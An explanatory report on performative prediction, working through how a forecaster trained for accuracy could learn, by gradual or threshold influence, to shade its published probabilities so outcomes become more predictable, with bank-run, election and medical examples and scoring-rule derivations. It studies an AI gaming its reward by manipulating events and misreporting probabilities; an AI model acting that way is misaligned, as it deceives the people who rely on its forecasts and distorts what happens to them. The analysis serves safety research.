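# Small and Gradual or Rare and Decisive: How a Trained Forecaster Could Learn to Influence What It Forecasts

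## How can a forecast change its own outcome, and why would training notice?

Many forecasts don't affect the event they predict. Forecasting a 20 percent chance of rain, for example, doesn't change whether it rains. But people act on forecasts, and sometimes their actions change what happens. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that brings about its own truth. A forecast can also make itself false, as when a warning prompts people to prevent what it warned of.

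Developers can train a forecasting system by rewarding it for accuracy. If the system's forecasts influence events, it could in principle earn more reward by making easily predicted outcomes more likely. Whether the system would learn to do this depends on how the influence works and on what the system tries during training.

### A letter and a bank run

Banks are the usual example, since a bank that everyone expects to fail may fail for that reason. On June 26, 2008, US Senator Charles Schumer wrote to two regulators with concerns about the viability of IndyMac, a California mortgage lender. The letter became public, and depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days. The government closed the bank on July 11. According to *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008), a press release from IndyMac's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision,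 this run was the "immediate cause" of the closure.

Government auditors took a different view. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) put the withdrawals at $1.55 billion and concluded that the run affected when the bank failed, but that the underlying cause was years of unsafe lending. IndyMac held $10.7 billion of loans it could no longer sell. The auditors' account is probably more reliable, because the regulator had its own supervision to defend.

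The wider record also supports the auditors. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reviewed about 160 years of US experience and found that runs often finished off insolvent banks but rarely caused strong ones to fail. The paper's simple model of a run shows where a public warning could still decide the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans, and owes depositors $90 million. If depositors wait and the loans come back at face value, everyone gets paid. If depositors rush in, the cash runs out, a receiver takes over, and the loans fetch perhaps 20 percent less, or $72 million. The bank still owes $80 million, so the run itself creates the $8 million shortfall that gives depositors reason to run.

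With these numbers, a run can be self-fulfilling only if the loans would return between about 89 and 111 percent of face value. If they would return less, the bank fails even without a run, and if they would return more, depositors get their money even after a run and have no reason to start one. A forecast of failure can therefore have much effect only on banks within that range.

### Forecasts that make themselves accurate

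Schumer's letter contained no probability. Suppose a newspaper's AI system publishes one, the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. This example comes from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). Write q for the forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and p(q) for the true probability of a run once q is published. We call p(q) the *influence function*. If nobody reads the newspaper, p(q) is constant. If readers panic easily, p(q) rises with q. Its steepness is the *influence slope*, b. With b = 0.5, raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the chance of a run by 5 percentage points.

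The slope can also be negative. In the summer of 2014, one projection had Ebola reaching 1.4 million cases by early 2015 without further intervention. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites it as a forecast that may have helped prevent the outcome it predicted. The projection became a call to arms for the international response, and the true count was far lower.

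A forecast is *self-consistent*, or a fixed point, when p(q) = q, so that it is accurate after its own effect is counted. Oesterheld and colleagues give their imaginary bank this influence function:

p(q) = q − 1.5 × (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

If the newspaper prints 30 percent, the chance of a run settles at 24.6 percent, so the forecast was too high. If it prints 75 percent, the chance becomes about 77 percent, so the forecast was slightly too low. The three forecasts that come out exactly right are 10, 60 and 90 percent. The newspaper could therefore print either 10 or 90 percent about the same bank on the same morning and be correct, even though a run is nine times as likely if it prints 90.

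Elections can have the same structure. The LessWrong post quotes an older paper on polling, which showed that a pollster can always publish at least one prediction that will come true without changing who wins. There may also be other predictions that would come true if published, but would make the other candidate win.

Checking a forecaster's record would not expose this kind of influence, because the record would look excellent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows formally that predictors can shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

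### Why honesty normally pays

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a forecast against what happened. The one used here is the Brier loss:

Brier loss = (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower loss is better. A forecaster who says 70 percent gets a loss of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

Now suppose that the true probability really is 70 percent. On average the forecaster loses 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Shading the forecast up to 80 percent raises the average loss to 0.22, and shading it down to 60 percent does exactly the same. A little algebra shows why. For a true probability p, the expected loss is

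(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which is greatest for a coin flip and zero for a certainty. When p is fixed, the forecaster can't change the second term and can improve only by shrinking the first, which it does by reporting q = p. A scoring rule is *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. The Brier loss is strictly proper.

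All of this rests on p staying put. Most writers on scoring rules leave that assumption unspoken, but *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a paper by McCarthy from 1956 that spelled it out: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". (The principal is whoever asked for the forecast.)

If the forecast q can affect the event, p becomes p(q) in both terms. The forecaster can then lower the loss by making the event more predictable as well as by being right about it, and the two aims can conflict. In the newspaper's bank example, the honest forecast of 10 percent has an expected loss of 0.090. If the paper prints 5 percent instead, readers are a little calmer and the chance of a run falls to about 8.5 percent. The expected loss falls to 0.079, even though the paper has understated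 the danger by 3.5 percentage points.

Choosing a different scoring rule does not restore the guarantee. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there is some influence function under which the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent, even when a single self-consistent forecast exists and the world damps the forecast's effect. Under fairly mild assumptions about which influence functions occur, a self-consistent forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never the best-scoring one. For yes-or-no events, however, a specially built rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes, provided the slope has a known limit. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found in a narrower model that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

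### Where the vocabulary comes from

Economic sociologists used the word "performative" for theories that help to create the markets they describe, according to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026). Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues later brought the word into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a lender rates an applicant as risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

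They distinguished two properties of a model that ordinary statistics doesn't need to separate. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data its own use would produce. For single probability forecasts under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are the self-consistent ones, and an optimal forecast is a *score-optimal* one, meaning that it has the best expected score once its effect on the outcome is counted.

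Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), published on LessWrong a few months earlier, describes a forecasting system that is designed to be accurate and ends up interfering with the world. If it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. The narrator worries that permanent tyranny might suit the machine, as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". Later in the story, a cluster of connections inside the system thinks strategically and survives because the learning algorithm keeps whatever produces useful information.

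The story is fiction and isn't evidence about what real training does, but it raises the question of how a forecaster would learn to exploit its influence, which the theorems about incentives mostly leave aside. Oesterheld and colleagues mainly study an expert who already knows p(q) and picks the forecast with the best expected score. A system in training starts without that knowledge, so if it comes to exploit its influence, something in the training process must have pushed it to do so.

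### What a learner gets to see

A trained system usually draws its answer to a question from a probability distribution, called its *policy*. Asked about the bank, it might mostly answer between 28 and 32 percent, and the *sampling spread* is how much these answers vary. A *policy gradient* method uses this variation to train the system. It samples some outputs, measures the reward each one earns, and adjusts the system to make outputs with better rewards more likely and those with worse rewards less likely. Here the reward would be the negative of the Brier loss. The method doesn't require a model of why one answer earned a better reward than another.

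Perdomo and colleagues point out that any problem of this kind can be recast as reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that includes policy gradients. But this matters only if the forecasts influence outcomes during training. A system trained on records of old bank failures can't affect any of them, so its rewards don't reflect any influence. For influence to show up in the rewards, the system has to publish its forecasts, people have to react to them, and the grade has to depend on what happens next.

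Even then, the *exploration gate* offers a reason for comfort. Its defenders would argue that training cannot reinforce a behavior whose reward never turns up in the samples. Suppose the forecaster could cause a panic, and so make a run nearly certain, by attaching one particular alarming sentence to its forecast, and that the untrained policy produces that sentence once in a billion draws. Over ten million draws, there is about a 1 percent chance that the sentence appears even once. If it never appears, training goes exactly as if the trick did not exist, however large the payoff. To learn the trick, the system would need an *exploratory leap*, a sampled output far from anything it usually produces.

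The argument is hard to fault as a claim about that sentence, but it treats influence as a separate action that the forecaster either takes or doesn't. In the newspaper example, influence comes from the forecast itself. Every forecast the paper prints has some effect on the bank, and a slightly different forecast has a slightly different effect.

Across the answers between 28 and 32 percent, the chance of a run rises from about 22.6 percent to about 26.6 percent. Forecasts of 28 and 32 are both too high by about 5.4 points, so the error term does not favour either. Yet the expected loss is 0.178 for the lower forecast and 0.198 for the higher one, almost entirely because the lower forecast makes a run less likely and the outcome more predictable. On average, a policy gradient would therefore favour the lower forecast partly for its effect on the depositors, and ordinary variation in the answers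 would be enough to produce this preference, without a large jump.

The 0.02 difference is an average. On any one day there is either a run or no run, and a forecast of 30 percent loses 0.49 if there is a run and 0.09 if there isn't. That variation is much larger than 0.02, so a learner may need a great many days to detect the difference. But a faint signal can still be learned from, and the exploration gate only prevents learning when there is no signal. How much it protects anyone therefore depends on the shape of p(q) near the forecasts that the system already makes.

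## What makes influence gradual in one case and all-or-nothing in another?

Whether a forecaster's influence is gradual or all-or-nothing depends mostly on how its readers make decisions. Influence is *marginal* when a slight change in the output slightly changes the outcome's probability, as it did for the bank run in the newspaper example. It is *all-or-nothing* when it appears only if the forecaster produces a specific output or crosses a threshold. For example, readers might ignore a forecast until it passes some level, or react to a phrase printed beside the number.

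### Four shapes of p(q)

The simplest influence function is a straight line, such as p(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q, whose slope is 0.5 at every forecast.

An S-curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. One example is

p(q) = 0.1 + 0.8 / (1 + e^(−20(q − 0.5)))

Near 30 percent, an extra point in the forecast adds about 0.3 points to the event's chance. Near 50 percent it adds about 4.

As an example of all-or-nothing influence, suppose a health ministry sends vaccines to a district whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is at least 50 percent, and the vaccines cut the true chance from 70 percent to 20 percent. All forecasts below 50 percent then have the same effect as each other, and so do all forecasts of 50 percent or more.

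The last shape is a flat line, where the published number has no effect but particular words do, like the alarming sentence described earlier. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20 percent whatever number the forecaster publishes, but 95 percent if the report contains that sentence. A plot of p against q for reports without that sentence would show no influence.

| Published forecast | Straight line | S-curve | Step | Flat, with ordinary wording |
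|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 34.5% | 11.2% | 70% | 20% |
| 31% | 35.5% | 11.8% | 70% | 20% |
| 49% | 44.5% | 46.0% | 70% | 20% |
| 51% | 45.5% | 54.0% | 20% | 20% |

A forecaster whose answers stay between 29 and 31 percent would have marginal influence under the straight line and the S-curve. It would have none over the ministry, even though the ministry reacts far more strongly than the other audiences once the forecast reaches 50 percent.

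The difference between the S-curve and the step is also a matter of degree. Replacing the 20 in the formula with 2,000 confines nearly the whole rise to between 49.8 and 50.2 percent. For a forecaster that rounds its answers to whole percentages, that curve is effectively a step.

### From one cutoff to many

The ministry produces a step in p(q) because one decision-maker applies one fixed rule. If the rule varies, the step can disappear. Suppose the ministry's cutoff depends on its vaccine stock and is equally likely, on any given day, to be anywhere between 40 and 60 percent. The ministry still either acts or doesn't, but p(q) is a probability averaged over the days on which the forecaster might publish q, so it now falls steadily from 70 to 20 percent as the forecast rises from 40 to 60 percent.

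Many recipients with different cutoffs have a similar effect. If each of 10,000 depositors withdraws once the forecast reaches a personal cutoff, raising the forecast from 30 to 31 percent adds withdrawals only from those whose cutoffs lie between those values. If there are 200 such depositors, withdrawals rise by 2 percent of all depositors, and if there are five, by 0.05 percent. The slope at q therefore depends on how many cutoffs lie near q, so a public that would panic at 60 percent may barely react to a rise from 30 to 31.

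But the newspaper forecasts whether the bank will run out of cash, and that has a cutoff of its own. The bank in the earlier illustration held $10 million in cash against $90 million of deposits, enough to pay about 11 percent of its depositors at once. If the depositors have equal balances, and their cutoffs follow a bell curve with an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, the bank has enough cash at any forecast up to about 38 percent and runs out at any higher one. Withdrawals rise smoothly with the forecast because depositors have different cutoffs, but the bank's limited cash makes the outcome all-or-nothing again.

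Unrelated deposits and withdrawals blur the threshold again. If they shift the bank's cash by a random amount each day, with a standard deviation of 3 percent of deposits, the chance of running out follows a steep S-curve, rising from about 7 percent at a forecast of 35 to about 94 percent at a forecast of 40.

### When people watch each other

These depositors react only to the forecast. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied people who react to one another. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of a group that person must see join a riot before joining too. In his example, 100 people in a square each have a different threshold, from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first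 person would break a window and nobody would follow.

Granovetter described the process with an equation. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, which is the same kind of fixed point as a self-consistent forecast. He then gave the crowd thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25 percent. As he increased their standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

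A forecast could cause such a jump if publishing a higher chance of unrest made each person very slightly readier to join. With a standard deviation of 12 and an average threshold of 25 percent, Granovetter's equation gives a riot of about four people. Lowering the average to 24.5 gives a riot of nearly everyone. The forecast's effect would then be gradual for each person but all-or-nothing for the crowd, so p(q) may not be smooth even when there are many recipients with varied cutoffs.

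Real crowds are probably less finely balanced than the one in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior in the model can make the collective outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group.

Who ends up in a crowd also depends partly on chance, as Granovetter pointed out. If 1 percent of people in a large city have each threshold from 0 to 99, about 37 percent of randomly drawn crowds of 100 will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody in them will start a riot. If a forecast of unrest raised the share of people with a threshold of 0 from 1 to 2 percent, only about 13 percent of crowds would lack such a person. Each crowd either starts to riot or doesn't, but the chance that it starts changes gradually with the share of people who have a threshold of 0.

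### Influence through the accompanying text

A forecaster that explains its forecasts produces both a number and the text around it. The true probability can depend on both, and p(q) describes how it changes with the number when the text stays the same. The Brier loss depends only on the number and the outcome, so the text can affect the loss only through what readers do.

Presentation can change what readers believe. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 members of a US survey panel a made-up Senate race. They randomly assigned each person to see the favored candidate's expected vote share, her chance of winning, or both. The same hypothetical polls gave her an expected share of 55 percent and an 87 percent chance of winning. On average, people who saw the 55 percent figure expected her to get 56.5 percent of the vote, while people who saw the 87 percent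 figure expected 64.6 percent. Adding a margin of error made no difference to how people judged the race.

The experiment compared a few fixed formats, so it can't show whether a wording halfway between two others would have had half the effect. With human readers, it might often have done so. A bank report could call the situation "uncomfortable", "worrying" or "grave", and each stronger word might persuade a few more depositors to withdraw their money. But suppose some depositors use an app that withdraws their money whenever a report contains the word "insolvent". The phrase "nearly bankrupt" would not trigger the app, however much it frightened a person. Text can influence people gradually because they interpret it, but its influence is all-or-nothing when it works through a rule that looks for an exact phrase.

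### Continuous reactions and the 1954 proofs

The shape of p(q) also determines whether an accurate public forecast is possible. Economists had worried that it might not be, because correcting a forecast for the public's reaction changes the reaction, which calls for another correction, and so on forever. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered this worry for a market in which suppliers respond to a published price forecast. Herbert Simon gave a similar answer for election polls that year. As Palacio-Vera explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), both papers showed that a correct public forecast exists if the quantities involved are bounded and the reaction is continuous, meaning it has no jumps.

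They used a theorem from topology, but a simpler argument is enough for a single probability. The gap between the true probability and the forecast is p(q) − q. It can't be negative when the forecast is 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive when the forecast is 100 percent. If the gap changes without jumping as q rises from 0 to 100 percent, it must be zero at some forecast, and that forecast is self-consistent. For the straight line above, the gap starts at +20 points, ends at −30, and is zero at a forecast of 40 percent.

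The argument fails for the ministry's step. The true chance is 20 points higher than the forecast just below the cutoff and 30 points lower at the cutoff, so the gap jumps from positive to negative without being zero. In the drawing below, the double lines are p(q) and the diagonal marks the points where the forecast would be right.

```
True chance of an outbreak (%)
100 |                              /
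 90 |                           /
 80 |                        /
 70 |===============      /
 60 |                  /
 50 |               /
 40 |            /
 30 |         /
 20 |      /        ================
 10 |   /
  0 |/
    +-------------------------------
     0              50            100
           Published forecast (%)
```

The step never meets the diagonal, so every forecast the ministry could receive is wrong. This depends on where the cutoff lies and whether crossing it raises or lowers the chance of the event. If the ministry acted only on forecasts of at least 80 percent, a forecast of 70 would come true. If crossing 50 percent raised the chance of the event from 20 to 70, as it might in a bank run, forecasts of 20 and 70 would both come true.

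Palacio-Vera's paper explains the direction of an audience's reaction by distinguishing two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be crowded. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In an audience of hermits, a higher forecast tends to lower the chance of the event, and if the reaction is continuous, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast. Trackers move the chance in the same direction as the forecast, so there can be several self-consistent forecasts.

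A forecaster can have proof that an accurate forecast exists without knowing how to find it. The philosopher Roger Buck took the 1954 theorem to mean that successive corrections would eventually catch up with the public's reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. If p(q) = 1 − q, a forecast of 50 percent is self-consistent. But a forecaster who publishes 30 percent finds that the chance is 70, corrects the forecast to 70, finds that the chance is now 30, and can go back and forth forever. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster could calculate the right forecast in advance only by knowing the whole reaction function, including how far people believe what it publishes.

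Later writers questioned how much the theorem covers. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Critics of Simon's paper also objected to its mathematics, noting for example that votes come in whole numbers, so turnout can't change continuously. This objection seems weak for large elections, because if the biggest jump in p(q) is a hundredth of a percentage point, the same argument still guarantees a forecast that is wrong by no more than that. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes the more serious objection that Simon's real burden of proof was empirical. The theorem assumes that people's reactions are a stable function of the forecast, and only evidence about people can establish that.

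Forecasters can also handle a step in the reaction by randomizing. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a randomized forecaster can be calibrated, in the sense of passing a chosen set of statistical tests, even when the reaction jumps. With the ministry, for example, a forecaster could publish 49.9 percent on 60 percent of days and 50 percent on the rest. Outbreaks would then follow on 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50 percent of days, almost exactly the average forecast. The forecaster would pass a test that can't distinguish 49.9 from 50, even though each forecast is off by at least 20 points.

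### What measurements of real reactions show

Elections provide some of the best evidence on the shape of people's reactions to forecasts. In a second experiment, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play five rounds of a voting game. Each player belonged to one of two teams and saw a randomly set forecast of their team's chance of winning. Voting cost $1. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

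Players voted less as the forecast moved away from even odds. A 20-point move lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a 40-point move lowered it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The second effect is double the first because the researchers fitted a straight line, so these numbers aren't evidence that the reaction is linear. Players saw randomly chosen forecasts across most of the range, so someone could use the same data to check whether an S-curve or a step fits better.

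The results count against a single cutoff shared by everybody. Voting cost $1, and a deciding vote would turn a $2 loss into a $2 gain, so a player who cared only about money would vote only if the chance of casting that vote was above 25 percent. Such players would vote only when the forecast was extremely close to even. Westwood and colleagues found that real players didn't follow this calculation. In a follow-up with 238 people, telling players that their group had about 32 members or about 512 made no detectable difference, although one vote matters much less in the larger group. The researchers explain this by suggesting that people have a rough sense of whether their vote might matter. If that sense differs from person to person, turnout would change gradually.

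The forecast of the vote share, which players saw alongside the chance of winning, had no detectable effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers varied the shares only within 10 points of even, and the estimated slope of −0.13 was close to the −0.17 for win probabilities. The vote-share forecasts may have varied too little for the experiment to detect their effect.

Turnout also affects p(q), the chance that a given candidate wins, only indirectly. Suppose 51 percent of an electorate prefers candidate A, 60 percent of each side normally votes, and a forecast gives A a 90 percent chance of winning. If turnout falls by 6.9 points on both sides, A still gets 51 percent of the vote. If it falls only among A's supporters, A gets about 48 percent and loses. Westwood and colleagues found no difference between the two sides in the game, which is closer to the first case.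 They suspect that real forecasts affect one side more than the other, because in 2016 their audience leaned left and Democrats were especially confident of winning. The experiment therefore supports a gradual effect on voting, but the effect on who wins could be anywhere from zero to decisive.

Most studies of real elections compare too few messages to show whether influence is gradual or all-or-nothing. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories in which turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were out, but that study compares only having the exit polls with not having them. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, showed people different polls during the 2010 elections for US state governors and asked them before and after how close they thought the race was. Westwood and colleagues list this among the studies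 that found no effect on turnout from messages sent by postcard, and add that nobody could verify that the recipients had read the cards. Even if they had, finding no effect from a few messages would not rule out a sudden change in turnout at a message the study didn't test.

A mistake by the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight may have caused a faster reaction. On election night in 2018, its live forecast briefly put the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives at 60 percent because it had misread partial vote counts. The Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50 percent, and yields on US government bonds rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point. But traders may have misread the same partial counts themselves, and a single spike isn't enough to show whether markets respond in proportion to a change in the forecast or only when it crosses a threshold.

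In medicine, steps can come from written rules. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* uses heart disease to show how a risk score can change treatment and therefore the risk itself. Suppose a clinic prescribes a drug to every patient with a score of at least 10 percent, and the drug cuts risk by a quarter. A patient whose untreated risk is 12 percent then has a true risk of 12 percent if the score is below 10, and 9 percent if it is 10 or more. No score is self-consistent for this patient, just as no forecast was for the ministry. Researchers can measure the size of this step well by comparing patients who scored just below the cutoff with similar patients who scored just above it, but the comparison can't show how doctors would respond to changes in scores far from the cutoff. If doctors use their own judgment and disagree about when to prescribe, the average reaction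 may again be gradual.

Researchers have also measured influence in online search, where the system's output is a ranking. *Performative Power* (2022) introduced a measure called *performative power*, the largest average change in users' behavior that a firm could cause by choosing any action from a specified set. The effect of any single action in the set is therefore a lower bound on performative power. The paper uses an example from an observational study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who compared search ads in the first and second slots on a page. The second slot got about 2.3 clicks per 100 views, and moving an ad up to the first slot added about 0.5, an increase of 21 percent.

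*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also describes a randomized experiment that used a browser extension to estimate how the position of search results affects clicks. Randomization makes it easier to separate the effect of a result's position from that of its quality. But both studies measure the effect of moving a result to a different position, which is already a discrete change. A ranking system usually sorts results by score, so a small increase in a result's score changes nothing until it overtakes the result above. Clicks in a single search therefore respond to the score in steps. But the gaps between neighboring scores differ across millions of searches, so a slightly higher score moves a result up in some searches and not in others, and the average number of clicks can rise smoothly.

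## How much does a small influence pay the forecaster?

A forecaster with a weak, gradual influence can improve its expected score only slightly by exploiting it. If each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a tenth of a point to the event's chance (a slope of 0.1), an honest forecast of 30 percent has an expected Brier loss of 0.2100, and the best distorted forecast has a loss of 0.2095. While the slope is small, the gain grows with its square. Once the slope passes one half, smooth influence can make 0 or 100 percent the best-scoring forecast.

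### How the expected loss changes with the forecast

The Brier loss is (1 − q)² if the event happens, which has probability p(q), and q² if it doesn't. The expected loss is therefore

L(q) = p(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − p(q))q² = p(q)(1 − 2q) + q²

The derivative of L gives the rate at which the expected loss changes as the forecast rises:

L′(q) = 2(q − p(q)) + p′(q)(1 − 2q)

Here p′(q) is the influence slope at the forecast q. The *accuracy term*, 2(q − p(q)), is negative when the forecast is too low and positive when it is too high, so it always pushes the forecast toward the true chance. If the forecast has no influence, this term is the whole derivative. The *influence term*, p′(q)(1 − 2q), comes from the forecast's effect on the event. If the slope is positive, this term pushes forecasts below 50 percent down and forecasts above 50 percent up.

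At a self-consistent forecast, the accuracy term is zero but the influence term usually isn't. An honest forecaster can therefore lower its expected loss by shifting its forecast slightly in the right direction, unless the slope is zero or the forecast is exactly 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a similar two-part expression for other smooth proper scoring rules and for events with more than two outcomes. In these cases too, an honest forecast between the extremes almost never scores best, because the influence term is zero there only by coincidence.

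### A worked example

Suppose a newspaper forecasts a bank run for fairly calm readers, whose reaction follows

p(q) = 0.27 + 0.1q

The self-consistent forecast is 30 percent, because 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30. Its expected loss is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.2100. At 30 percent, the derivative's accuracy term is zero and its influence term is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so a slightly lower forecast has a lower expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.6q − 0.44 = 0, or q = 0.275. If the newspaper prints 27.5 percent, the chance of a run becomes 29.75 percent and the expected loss falls to 0.2095.

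The formula from the start of the report, which splits the expected loss into squared error and unpredictability, shows where the improvement comes from.

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Squared error | Unpredictability, p(1 − p) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.00% | 0 | 0.21000 | 0.21000 |
| 29% | 29.90% | 0.00008 | 0.20960 | 0.20968 |
| 27.5% | 29.75% | 0.00051 | 0.20899 | 0.20950 |
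| 25% | 29.50% | 0.00203 | 0.20798 | 0.21000 |
| 20% | 29.00% | 0.00810 | 0.20590 | 0.21400 |

A lower forecast calms readers, which makes a run less likely and the outcome easier to predict. This benefit grows roughly in proportion to the distortion. The penalty for error grows with the square of the distortion, so it is tiny at first and catches up later. At a forecast of 27.5 percent, the newspaper gains about 0.0010 from the more predictable outcome and loses about 0.0005 to error. At 25 percent, the penalty cancels the benefit.

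The best-scoring forecast is therefore slightly miscalibrated. When the newspaper forecasts a 27.5 percent chance of a run, runs happen 29.75 percent of the time. An auditor would need about 1,650 such forecasts for the 2.25-point gap to reach two standard errors.

Perdomo and colleagues give an equivalent example with a biased coin, whose chance of heads depends partly on the score that a model assigns to it. The model's parameter measures how far its prediction lies from even odds. In their notation, the parameter is μ/(1 − ε) for the stable model and μ/(1 − 2ε) for the optimal one, where ε is the strength of the influence. With μ = 0.18 and ε = 0.1, the predictions lie 20 and 22.5 percentage points from even odds, which correspond to the newspaper's forecasts of 30 and 27.5 percent.

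If the event becomes less likely as the forecast rises, the distortion reverses. With p(q) = 0.33 − 0.1q, the self-consistent forecast is again 30 percent, but the best-scoring one is about 31.7 percent. The forecaster exaggerates the danger because people's response to the warning lowers the true chance, to about 29.8 percent. In both cases, the distortion makes the outcome more certain.

### The gain shrinks faster than the distortion

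For any straight-line influence function with slope b below one half, the best forecast and its advantage have simple formulas, as long as the best forecast lies between 0 and 100 percent. Write q* for the self-consistent forecast. Then

best forecast − q* = −b(0.5 − q*) / (1 − 2b)

gain in expected loss = b²(0.5 − q*)² / (1 − 2b)

When b is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the distortion is roughly proportional to b and the gain to b². In the table, the self-consistent forecast stays at 30 percent and only the slope changes.

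| Influence slope, b | Best-scoring forecast | True chance after publication | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.80% | 30.00% | 0.000004 |
| 0.05 | 28.89% | 29.94% | 0.00011 |
| 0.1 | 27.50% | 29.75% | 0.00050 |
| 0.2 | 23.33% | 28.67% | 0.0027 |
| 0.3 | 15.00% | 25.50% | 0.0090 |

Raising the slope from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the distortion about 12 times as large and the gain about 120 times as large, so a forecaster with very little influence has very little to gain from using it.

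The derivative at the honest forecast is 0.4b in this example, so the incentive there shrinks only in proportion to the slope. The total gain shrinks faster because a smaller slope also brings the best forecast closer to the honest one, so the incentive acts over a shorter distance. Whether a learner would respond to such a weak incentive depends on its training method and number of trials.

The distortion and the gain also depend on how far the honest forecast is from 50 percent. With b = 0.1 and an honest forecast of 10 percent, the best-scoring forecast is 5 percent and the gain is 0.002, four times the gain in the newspaper example. If the honest forecast is 50 percent, as with p(q) = 0.45 + 0.1q, honesty already scores best. The event is then as unpredictable as it can be, and a tiny shift in its probability barely changes p(1 − p). The forecaster would need a large shift to benefit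 much, and with a slope of 0.1, the loss from the forecast error needed to produce that shift would exceed the benefit.

### When the slope reaches one half

The calculations so far rely on the expected loss being *convex*, or bowl-shaped, so that there is one lowest point and the loss rises on either side of it. For a straight-line influence function, the rate at which L′ changes is

L″(q) = 2 − 4b

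This is positive below b = 0.5, so the loss is bowl-shaped. At 0.5 the loss is a straight line. Above 0.5 it is dome-shaped, with its lowest points at the ends.

Suppose p(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. The only self-consistent forecast is 50 percent, with an expected loss of 0.25. Publishing 0 percent makes the true chance 20 percent, and publishing 100 percent makes it 80 percent. The expected loss is 0.20 in both cases. Each extreme forecast is off by 20 points, but it makes the event predictable enough that the expected loss is still lower than at 50 percent.

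The honest forecast, 50 percent, is also the worst-scoring forecast here. The derivative of the loss is still zero there, but only because the loss is at its highest. Moving to 51 percent lowers the loss by just 0.00002, and each further step in the same direction lowers it by more than the last. This doesn't require a threshold in the readers' reactions, since the true chance changes by the same 0.6 points for every point in the forecast.

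When b is exactly 0.5 and p(q) = 0.25 + 0.5q, every forecast from 0 to 100 percent has an expected loss of 0.25. The accurate forecast of 50 percent therefore scores no better on average than a forecast of 0, which is wrong by 25 percentage points.

The bowl disappears at a slope of one half, but the best-scoring forecast can reach an extreme at a much smaller slope. If the honest forecast is 30 percent, the best-scoring forecast reaches zero at a slope of 0.375. If it is 2 percent, a slope of about 0.04 is enough. Between these slopes and one half, the loss is still a bowl, but its lowest point is below zero, where no forecast is possible.

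*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves a more general condition for the loss to be a bowl. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ − 2εβ, where γ measures how strongly the ordinary loss curves upward, β how smooth it is, and ε how sensitive the world is to the prediction. For the Brier loss, γ and β are both 2, so this lower bound is 2 − 4ε, which changes sign at the same point, ε = 1/2.

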